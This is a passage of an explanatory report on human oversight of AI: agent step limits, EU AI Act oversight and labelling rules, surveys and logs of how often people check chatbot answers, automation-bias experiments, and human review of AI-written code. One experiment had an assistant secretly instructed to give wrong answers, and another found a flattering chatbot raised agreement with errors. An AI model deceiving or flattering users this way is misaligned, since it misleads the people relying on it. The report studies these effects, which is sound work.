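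Teams also limit what an agent can do before a person looks at its work. In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Six of the interviewed teams give their agents read-only access. On one of these teams, the agent diagnoses a fault and proposes a repair, but an engineer carries it out. Three other teams let agents act only in a sandbox, a copy of the system where mistakes do no damage.

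People do all this work partly because few tasks give quick feedback. Coding agents can compile their code and run tests, but the insurance team may learn of an error only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval, which makes p and L hard to estimate.

Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their professional networks, and the teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. Models have also improved a lot since 2025, so teams may now let agents take more steps.

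Many companies probably don't have the numbers needed to calculate a threshold. In a survey of 27 AI product companies for *AlphaEval* (2026), 26% had no explicit evaluation criteria and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. A successful demonstration is a poor substitute for those numbers. In Ahuja's study, 57 of 72 configurations got everything right in at least one run on one case, but only 32 met the requirements for regular use, which covered accuracy across all runs, consistency, real citations and informative confidence scores.

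### Where EU law calls for a person

The law limits how far a company can rely on such calculations for some outputs. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, grade students or assess people's credit, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An ordinary refund assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

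*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its outputs and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to review every output.

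The EU AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for making developers responsible for raising awareness of automation bias. The paper argues that this doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the context of its use cause the bias.

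Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the deadlines as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that text is exempt if it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A chatbot answer that only the person asking can see isn't published, so this rule doesn't cover the shop's refund answers either.

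Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) define human review as a deliberate examination of the content's substance by someone with relevant knowledge. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling, approving a text after a quick glance or running an automated review isn't enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies.

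A news site must therefore label any AI-written article that no person has properly examined, however low its estimated risk. It can't have editors read only the articles that an automated check flags and leave the rest unlabelled. Under the guidelines, for example, an article doesn't qualify for the exemption if a second AI system edits it and a human editor checks only its grammar. An AI-generated safety warning qualifies if a public official approves it and the relevant agency takes responsibility for it.

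Publishers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the labelling rule. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that signatories commit to maintaining policies for review before publication. Fines for breaking the rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small and medium-sized companies. For a routine article, adding a label costs far less than a proper review.

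## How often people check chatbot answers

If no employee reviews an answer, the customer is the last person who can catch a mistake in it. Researchers have measured how often people check answers by asking them, recording what they click and reading what they type to the chatbot next. The results range from 1% to almost 100%. Some are percentages of people and others are percentages of answers, and each method misses some kinds of check.

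### What users report

In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot or similar AI tool at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Only 14 said they always verified answers, and 39 said they never did. The other 947 checked some answers but not all.

That middle group could include both someone who has checked a single answer and someone who checks all but one in fifty. The survey's other questions don't narrow this down much. On a five-point scale of agreement, respondents averaged 3.41 for the statement that they often double-check AI answers and 3.12 for the statement that they don't check unless something seems obviously false, both close to the midpoint.

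The figure of 14 may be too low. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as searching online, reading the chatbot's sources or talking to an expert. If they counted only people who always took all seven steps as always verifying, someone who looks up every answer but never talks to an expert would be in the middle group.

The most common ways to check an answer were searching online, reviewing the chatbot's own sources and reading what other internet users had written. People rarely compared several chatbots or asked a chatbot how confident it was. Much of the checking therefore happens outside the chatbot, where its developer can't observe it. When asked why they checked, 58.5% said they wanted to be sure of the facts for themselves, 52.2% said they wanted to be sure before sharing them, and 38.9% said they checked when the subject was important.

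In a smaller survey, a much larger share of people said they always check. Ryser and colleagues questioned 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. A quarter described adjusting their checks to the consequences of an error. For example, one participant checked facts for a university essay, while others didn't check general knowledge.

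The 38% figure is hard to believe because some participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted to using AI summaries uncritically. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the sample may be unusually careful. The questionnaire showed people an example of a hallucination, which may have encouraged them to claim good habits. For comparison, Ryser and colleagues cite an index by the consultancy EY in which only 27% of users in Germany verified AI content.

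### What employees report

The most quoted workplace figure comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey in 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. 66% of employees reported that they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. Ryser and colleagues incorrectly cite this as evidence that 66% of employees trust AI output without checking it.

When asked how often they had used AI output without checking it, 34% of employees answered "never", 24% "rarely", and 42% "sometimes" or more often. The last two groups make up the 66% who had done so at all, a figure that includes an employee who skipped only one check in a year.

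The same survey asked about five good habits, including verifying the accuracy of AI output before using it and considering the tool's limitations. For each habit, between 42% and 56% of employees said they did it most of the time or always, and no more than 7% said they never did. A newspaper could therefore cite this survey to report either that two-thirds of employees don't check AI output or that about half check it regularly. KPMG and the University of Melbourne warn that careless use may be more common than employees reported, because people like to present themselves well even in an anonymous survey.

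Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, a survey of more than 1,000 employed Americans, gives a somewhat more favourable picture. It found that 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. But "review" is weaker than "verify", and respondents could reasonably have counted reading an email through before sending it. Resume Now is also a commercial site, not a research institute.

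Less is known about what whole organisations do. The newest figures come from *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* by ISACA, an association for people who work in IT auditing, security and governance. They cover actions taken by AI systems, not written answers. Of the respondents, 36% said people at their organisation approve most AI actions before the system carries them out. Another 26% said people review selected decisions afterwards, and 11% said people step in only when alerted to a possible problem.

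Probably fewer than the 36% approve every action, since that answer covers "most" actions. Another 20% of respondents didn't know how their organisation oversees AI decisions. Even respondents who know that a colleague must approve each action may not know whether that colleague reads what they approve.

### Students who learned to check

The highest rates come from *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (Nizamani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 211 undergraduates at an American university after each of seven assignments. Depending on the assignment, between 93% and 100% of those who had used a language model reported checking its output in at least one way.

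Several features of the study push this figure up. The course taught students how language models work and how to judge their reliability, so students knew which answer their teachers hoped for. The study also left out the 36% of consenting students who hadn't completed all seven questionnaires. Most importantly, the question covered a whole assignment, so a student who sent ten prompts and checked one reply could truthfully report having checked.

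The study also counted "manual reasoning", or thinking through whether an answer makes sense, as a check. Students relied on this alone in 18.8% of cases and did no checking in another 3.1%. In the remaining 78%, they ran tests or searched the web.

How students checked the output depended on the assignment. In an algorithms assignment, 87.8% of the students who used a language model tested its output, compared with 27.5% for a report on the usability of a design. This difference is partly because the algorithms assignment required students to write tests, while a design report has nothing to run. For the report, 56% searched the web, the highest share for any assignment.

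### What people click

Click data don't depend on people's memory or honesty. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults installed an app that recorded the pages they visited in March 2025. The researchers then repeated the participants' 68,879 Google searches to see which produced an AI summary, and 12,593 did. Participants clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of their visits to results pages with an AI summary.

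The 1% is often taken to mean that almost nobody checks AI summaries, but it leaves out several ways of checking:

- In another 8% of visits, people clicked on an ordinary search result below the summary. Some of them may have wanted to confirm what they had just read.
- People who doubted a summary could also search again with different words. The study counted this as continuing to search, with no way of knowing the reason.
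- The researchers collected at most three source links per summary, and most summaries had three or more. They missed clicks on any further sources.
- They repeated the searches in April, when Google may have shown a different summary or none.

But some people who clicked on a source probably just wanted to read more, so the 1% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for checking. It does show that people very rarely use the links Google provides for checking. People ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

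People clicked on ordinary results in 8% of visits when Google showed a summary and 15% when it didn't. The summary may not be the only cause, because the two groups of searches differed. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop usually wants to visit its website, while someone who asks a question may need only the answer.

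People also have little reason to check a fact they looked up on Google if not much depends on it. Ouyang and Narechania gave 12 undergraduates a better reason to check by asking them to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The researchers gave no instructions about references and recorded how often the students hovered over a reference or clicked on it. Both rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students still rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5, including some with poor references.

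Even at these low rates, the students may have done a fair amount of checking. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If the 12% is a share of references, the students opened about one page per answer, which could be enough for a short factual question. If it is a share of answers, they opened no references for most answers. Students might also be able to judge some of the answers without a source, such as the one on why leaves change colour in autumn. With only 12 participants, the study is too small to show how often students in general open references.

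Watching people in person reveals checks that a click recorder misses. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academic researchers who thought aloud while looking for information with a language model of their choice. The participants had trouble telling which sources an answer was based on, and some answers didn't match the sources they cited. Sixteen people are too few to estimate how often people check answers, and people may check more than usual when they know someone is watching.

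### What people type next

Chat logs cover far more people than an observer could watch. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed conversations, mostly with ChatGPT, that users had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. The study paired each answer with the user's next message and kept the 368,644 pairs in which the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. A language model then sorted the users' messages into three groups.

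Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that refunds cover sale items. A customer who replies "Where does the policy say that?" is checking the answer, because they ask for support without offering a different answer. A customer who replies "The policy says I can only exchange them" is challenging it, and one who replies "Great, how do I send it back?" is accepting it.

Users checked the answer (asked for evidence) or challenged it (objected) in 28.7% of the pairs. The paper doesn't split this total between checks and challenges, but it does report what users did next. In the message after accepting an answer, 8.2% checked, 10.1% challenged, 64.8% accepted again, and the rest didn't respond to a checkable claim. After a challenge, 34.6% challenged again and 10.4% checked. Checks outnumbered challenges only when the previous message was also a check. The 28.7% therefore probably includes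 more challenges than checks, partly because the paper counted messages that did both as challenges.

The logs don't show what users did outside the conversation, which distorts the result because outside checks tend to appear only when the user finds a mistake. A customer who looks up the policy and finds that the assistant was wrong may come back and object, and the log records a challenge. If the policy confirms the answer, the customer carries on, and the log records acceptance.

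Biswas and Lin also had to leave out every answer that received no reply. The last answer in a conversation is often the one the user acts on, and it may be the one they verify elsewhere. The checks that do appear in the logs are weak, because a user who types "Are you sure?" is asking the same model that may have made the error.

The labels are reasonably accurate. One person reviewed samples without seeing the model's decisions and agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels. Nobody has measured how many checks the model missed.

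### A few sceptical conversations

The average was 28.7%, but conversations varied widely. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%).

A user who had just questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next than a user who hadn't. Most of that difference arises because users are more sceptical throughout some conversations than others, not because questioning one answer leads them to question the next. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the difference almost disappeared, although it was somewhat larger in long conversations.

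In 31.9% of the logged answers, the assistant appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.33% of all answers contained a web address. Taken at face value, these figures mean that users who wanted to verify such a claim usually had to find the source themselves.

The 31.9% figure for appeals to authority is probably too high. A program found them by searching for certain phrases, and when a person reviewed about 20 of its hits, only two-thirds were real. Applying that rate to all the hits would reduce the figure to about 21% and the ratio to 16 to 1. The 1.33% is probably too low, because the saved conversations don't always include the links that users saw on screen. Only 0.5% of the saved answers from Perplexity contain web addresses, even though the service searches the web and shows its sources. The gap between claimed and visible evidence was therefore probably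 smaller in real use, by an amount that can't be measured from the saved conversations.

### When the output looks finished

Anthropic (2026) studied 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 in which people went back and forth several times with its Claude models. It used language models to search each conversation for 11 behaviours that it considers signs of skilled use, including checking facts.

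About one conversation in eight produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations than in others, but they were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), point out missing context (5.2 points) or question the model's reasoning (3.1 points).

A polished document may look as if it needs no checking. Anthropic also offers two less worrying explanations. People who want a web page may care more about its appearance than about facts, and people may check output in ways that don't appear in the conversation, such as running a program or getting a colleague's comments on a draft.

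Users who built on earlier answers and refined them were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning as users who didn't, and four times as likely to notice missing context. The same people may do both, or a difficult task may call for both, so this doesn't establish that refining an answer makes people more critical. The sample also excludes people who asked one question and left, so it probably overstates how much the average user examines answers.

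### One user, many percentages

The numbers in these studies can differ enormously even when people behave in exactly the same way. Take an employee who asks a chatbot 20 questions in a week, all for one project. She looks up three of the answers on other websites, opens a cited source for a fourth and asks "Are you sure?" about a fifth. She has checked 5 of 20 answers, or 25%. Suppose she replied to 10 of the answers in all, and accepted the other nine. The studies would record her like this:

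| Way of measuring | How she appears |
|---|---|
| Survey of users, as in Warren and colleagues | One of the 94.7% who check sometimes |
| Ever relied on unevaluated output, as in KPMG and the University of Melbourne | One of the 66% who have |
| Any check during a task, as in Nizamani and colleagues | One of the 93–100% who checked |
| Clicks on cited sources, as in Pew Research Center | 1 of 20 answers, or 5% |
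| Replies in the chat log, as in Biswas and Lin | 1 of 10 answers, or 10% |

None of these rows gives the true figure of 25%. Measuring it would require a study that recorded the same people's chats and the rest of their browsing, and even that would miss checks made offline, such as a phone call to a colleague.

Whichever method is used, most regular users check some answers and very few check everything. Only 4% of Warren and colleagues' respondents and 11% of Ryser and colleagues' said they never check. People may exaggerate how often they check, but the logs show that many users question answers. The main evidence against the second conclusion is the 38% in Ryser and colleagues' survey, some of whom contradicted their own answers. About half of the employees in the KPMG study reported regular checks, but checking "most of the time" still leaves some answers unchecked.

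The claims that two-thirds of employees don't check AI output and that 99% of people accept Google's summaries unchecked are both misreadings. The 1% from 2025 and the 28.7% from 2026 are not comparable, so they don't show that people have become more careful.

A low rate of checking isn't necessarily a problem, because many answers aren't worth checking. Which answers people check matters more. If one answer in ten is wrong, the employee in the example receives 100 wrong answers among 1,000. If she checks 250 at random and never misses an error, she finds about 25 of the wrong answers and relies on the rest. If she could tell which answers were doubtful, the same 250 checks could catch all 100. Several of Ryser and colleagues' participants tried to do this by verifying answers that seemed strange or illogical to them. That works for errors that look odd, but not for plausible ones such as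 a wrong refund period.

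## Why people accept answers without checking

Overreliance, or accepting wrong AI answers, is a form of automation bias, which psychologists were already studying in the 1990s. This bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People may follow wrong advice, as when a customer sends back a sale jacket because the shop's AI assistant gave the wrong refund policy. They may also miss a problem because the system's answer omits it, such as the shop's rule against taking back worn clothes.

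Experiments have tested some of the proposed causes, but the evidence for others, such as a lack of expertise or pressure at work, comes mostly from interviews, correlations and comparisons with other kinds of work.

### An assistant that was secretly wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers to short reasoning puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

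Participants with access to the assistant could open a chat window beside each puzzle and ask GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for help. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation either way. About half of its answers were wrong.

In the first experiment, 238 people in a university laboratory could use the assistant and 121 couldn't. The first group opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

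The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence. Including the puzzles for which nobody opened the chat, people followed a wrong answer about 42% of the time. Many people also reach that wrong answer on their own. People without the assistant got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and people whose assistant was wrong got 68.5% wrong, a difference of 14.3 percentage points. If the assistant affected only the puzzles for which people opened it, its wrong answers lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points, which is still a large effect for a mistake that simple addition can expose.

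Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer with little scrutiny. However, they infer the lack of scrutiny from the final answer, so they count someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing the same as someone who copied the answer unread.

### Deadlines, pay and feedback

The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the assistant, the deadline cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed the assistant's wrong answers about as often with the deadline (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but the deadline made them worse at correcting the assistant. Across all three experiments, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and then solved the puzzle themselves only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than people without it.

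In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

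Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Feedback may have worked by showing people that the assistant made mistakes, which the other group couldn't easily learn.

The table shows how many puzzles people solved, including those for which they had access to the assistant but didn't open it.

| | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Average with assistant |
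|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 51.3% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

### When following is reasonable

Following a tool that is usually right can be sensible. When a person can't check an assistant's answer, following it is the better choice if the assistant is more likely to be right than the person working alone. Today's assistants answer about nine in ten plain factual questions correctly, which is more than most people could manage on unfamiliar subjects. Shaw and Nave agree, writing that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

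The assistant was wrong half the time, so someone who copied every answer would have solved about 50% of the puzzles. That is slightly more than the 45.8% that people working alone solved in the first experiment. The group with the assistant averaged 51.3%. On these figures, access to a very unreliable assistant did no harm overall.

The paid group in the third experiment is a better test. Its members solved 64.2% of the puzzles without the assistant, so copying every answer would have lowered their score by about 14 percentage points. They still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they received. They may have opened the chat mainly for puzzles they couldn't solve, in which case following its answers lowered their score by less than this estimate.

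People could also have checked the answer by adding the prices of the bat and the ball, which takes a few seconds. In the first experiment, participants earned nothing extra for being right, so they had little reason to make even that effort. When a right answer was worth 20 cents, they rejected wrong answers twice as often, as we would expect if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, but they still accepted more than half of them.

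In the first experiment, the assistant raised people's confidence by about twice as much as their accuracy. People with the assistant rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Confidence didn't fall significantly for people who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant. In the third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the assistant had been right or wrong, so they couldn't use their confidence to decide which answers to check.

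### Trust and a friendly tone

Shaw and Nave's participants had no search engine, but Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people a chatbot and a web search button, and recorded which pages they opened. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's answer on the screen from the start. The chatbot was wrong on three of them. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong one was Asian elephants.

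Whether people checked depended mostly on the person. 82 participants opened at least one ordinary website for every one of the six questions, while 63 never opened any. Participants probably checked more often than people do in everyday life, because they had a search button in front of them and had agreed to install software that tracked their browsing. They were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They opened websites more often if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but that belief led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

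In one study, people who trusted chatbots more opened fewer outside sources and agreed with more wrong answers. One participant, who used ChatGPT all day, said, "I kind of blindly trust it". Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers. Both studies show only a correlation between trust and overreliance, because neither varied trust and both measured it after the task, when participants' experience with the assistant could have changed it.

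Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned half of their participants to a neutral chatbot and half to a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The tone made no clear difference to how often people checked answers, but the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. The estimated effect was nearly as large for right answers, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. A warm tone may therefore make people agree more in general, not only when the chatbot is wrong.

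The warm tone didn't significantly reduce accuracy. Each question had three wrong options, so some people who agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have chosen a different wrong one.

Opening more websites didn't make people more accurate either, partly because the researchers took each wrong answer from misleading search results. Someone who looked up the mirror question could easily find a page that named elephants, and participants often seemed to treat one matching source as enough. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the tools may not have been the reason.

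### Checking has no natural end

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) defines the "verification burden" as the work, time and mental effort of checking AI output. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), Karen Feigh, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, explains why this burden can be heavy. Someone writing a report usually knows when it is good enough, but someone checking it doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like.

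Suppose a report has a 50% chance of containing one error, and each careful reading has a 50% chance of finding it. After one reading that finds nothing, the chance that the report still contains an error is 33%. After two it is 20%, and after three 11%. Each reading takes as long as the one before but lowers the chance by less, and no number of readings brings it to zero. In practice, a second reading by the same person would help even less, because people tend to overlook the same things twice.

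Finding an error creates more work, since someone has to correct the report and check it again. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had identified if fixing it took more effort. Checking can also feel pointless because it often finds no errors. Feigh adds that people tend to believe text that is easy to read, so a fluent answer seems to need less checking. That could explain why people check facts less often in conversations that produce polished documents, although there are other possible explanations.

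*Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) describes how time pressure affects checking at hackathons, events where teams build software in a short time. Participants who normally checked AI output said they couldn't always do so there. Checking competed for time with building, debugging and presenting, and it seemed to be among the first things they cut. These are participants' own accounts of their behaviour. Shaw and Nave's deadline experiment supports them only in part, because it measured how well people corrected wrong answers, and people have little to plan or cut in a 30-second puzzle.

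### Not knowing what a good answer looks like

A customer who has never read a shop's returns policy has no reason to doubt an AI answer such as "Refunds cover sale items". Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* explains that people without the relevant knowledge can't judge whether an answer is sound, and may not recognise it as the cause when something later goes wrong.

The people who most need help from generative AI may be the least able to check its answers. *Verified, not generated* (2026) argues this about university students, since weaker students lack the subject knowledge needed to check an explanation. Students with jobs or long commutes also have less time to check.

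Using AI can also cause people to lose the knowledge they need to check it. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university. One had relied on ChatGPT for statistical code so heavily that they forgot how to set up a basic table of data. The student accepted code containing a function that produced the expected results instead of using the real data, and later noticed that a graph stayed the same whatever data they entered. Shaw and Nave cite an observational study that raises a similar concern that doctors who use AI during colonoscopies may become worse at performing them without it.

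In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they were familiar with a topic agreed with more of the chatbot's wrong answers than other people did. People who knew more about how chatbots work chose the right answer more often when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check more often.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied harder judgements than puzzles or trivia. They had 416 paid raters answer questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Three raters judged each item, and the study used their most common answer. In one condition the raters worked without AI help, and in another they saw up to three possible answers from an AI model, each with a short reason.

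The raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it. With help, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the items that the model got right when it answered alone, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items it got wrong. A second form of help, in which a different model divided the task into steps and filled in most of the answers, produced the same pattern. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown that the raters were correcting fewer of the model's errors.

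Showing raters several possible answers didn't stop them from accepting wrong ones. In a lie-detection test, when the model's top answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time, even though the answers appeared in random order and without confidence scores. Shi and colleagues treat their comparison as observational, so the model's help may not have caused the whole drop in accuracy. They also identified the model's errors from separate answers, which didn't always match the advice raters saw.

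The raters weren't doctors or other specialists, but professionals can also make mistakes when using AI. Feigh cites a large study of consultants in which using AI led more of them to a wrong conclusion on some tasks. That result doesn't show whether they skipped a check or checked and missed the error. Feigh also cites a study in which AI-generated reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones, where they needed help most.

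### Rare errors are easier to miss

Airport security staff miss unusual threats more often than common ones. According to Feigh, this is because people searching for something rare easily conclude that it isn't there. The same could happen to people who check AI answers, although looking for a false claim in a text is very different from looking for a threat in a bag.

People can stop checking answers without getting worse at spotting errors. Suppose 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones seem slightly off to a reader. If half of all answers are wrong, an answer that seems off has a 78% chance of being wrong, so it is worth checking. If only one answer in 100 is wrong, that chance falls to 3.4%. A reader who has checked many answers that seemed off and found nothing wrong will start to ignore the feeling.

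After that, the reader catches only errors that look obviously wrong, say 30% of them. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and the reader catches 70% of them, leaving 30. If a better assistant makes only 10 errors but the reader catches 30% of them, 7 remain. The reader is still better off with the better assistant, but the number of remaining errors falls only to about a quarter, even though the assistant makes a tenth as many.

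This suggests that Shaw and Nave's experiments could understate how often people follow a wrong answer in everyday use. Their assistant was wrong half the time, so participants had far more chances to become suspicious than users of a current assistant would. The experiments never varied the error rate, so this is an inference from security screening and the calculation above.

### Who pays for a skipped check

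Suppose an employee needs 10 minutes to check an AI-written summary, and one summary in five contains an error that wastes two hours of a colleague's time. If the check catches every error, it saves the colleague an average of 24 minutes per summary, so it is worthwhile for the company. But if the company counts only how many summaries each employee finishes, an employee who checks has less time to finish summaries and gets no credit for the time the colleague saves.

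*AI Debt* describes this as a debt that one person takes on and another often has to repay. *The Verification Shift* (Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, 2026) argues that AI undermines traditional performance targets, because a first draft now takes almost no time and the valuable work is assessing it. Matthias Fahn and Jin Li want companies to reward people for catching subtle errors, which is work that managers rarely see. These are arguments about how companies should work, and none of them measures how often employees skip checks because of their targets.

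Interviews offer some evidence of pressure to use AI. Of the 36 students Viana and colleagues interviewed, 29 said they used it because it was efficient, 17 because of their institution's demands and 15 because their peers used it. But 31 said they checked its output against other sources. Outside pressure may therefore better explain why people keep using a tool they distrust than why they don't check its output.

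Pressure can also lead to more checking. A software engineer in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described reading AI output line by line because "I'm accountable for it". The engineer found this more tiring than working without AI.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes closest to testing workplace incentives, and it suggests that rewarding accuracy can help. But its participants learned within seconds whether they were right, whereas an employee who passes on a wrong market forecast may not find out for a year. By then, people may have forgotten who was responsible for checking it.

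## Human review of AI-written code and agent actions

Software projects record who proposed each change to the code, who commented on it, who approved it and when, whereas there is usually no record of whether a customer checked a chatbot's answer. These records now cover a lot of AI output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

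### The path of a pull request

Suppose an AI agent has to correct the shop's refund function, which wrongly gives refunds on sale items. The change usually goes through these steps:

1. The agent edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and opens a pull request that shows which lines it wants to change.
2. Unit tests run automatically, and often an AI reviewer adds comments.
3. A person reads the change and can comment on particular lines, request changes or approve it.
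4. The agent or its user revises the code, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. Someone merges the branch into the main code or closes the pull request without merging it.

Many projects set up GitHub, a site that hosts code, to block a merge until the tests pass and someone other than the author approves. Others let authors merge their own work. Reviewers can approve without commenting, so the record may show only which account approved which version, not whether anyone read the code.

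### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

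The company's total output grew by a factor of 3.1 but its number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated review took over much of the work.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
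| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Although the percentages fell, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, which implies that people commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. That is almost no change per reviewer, and the median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures only capture errors that someone soon notices and corrects. A refund function that wrongly pays out on a few sale items a month could stay in use for a long time.

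In the study, all developers got automated review at about the same time, so its effect can't be separated from that of other changes. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest, so other companies may see a smaller increase in output.

### 61% unreviewed, or 12%?

Studies of public code seem to disagree about how much AI-written code people review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by other AI agents, and the remaining 15.9% had some human participation.

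*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged pull requests by AI agents that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly 12% in February 2026. For pull requests by people, the share was steady at about 14%.

The 61% and the 12% measure different things. Duma and colleagues' 61% leaves out pull requests that only an AI reviewed, so the figure to compare with Agarwal and colleagues' is 84%. Several other differences widen the gap:

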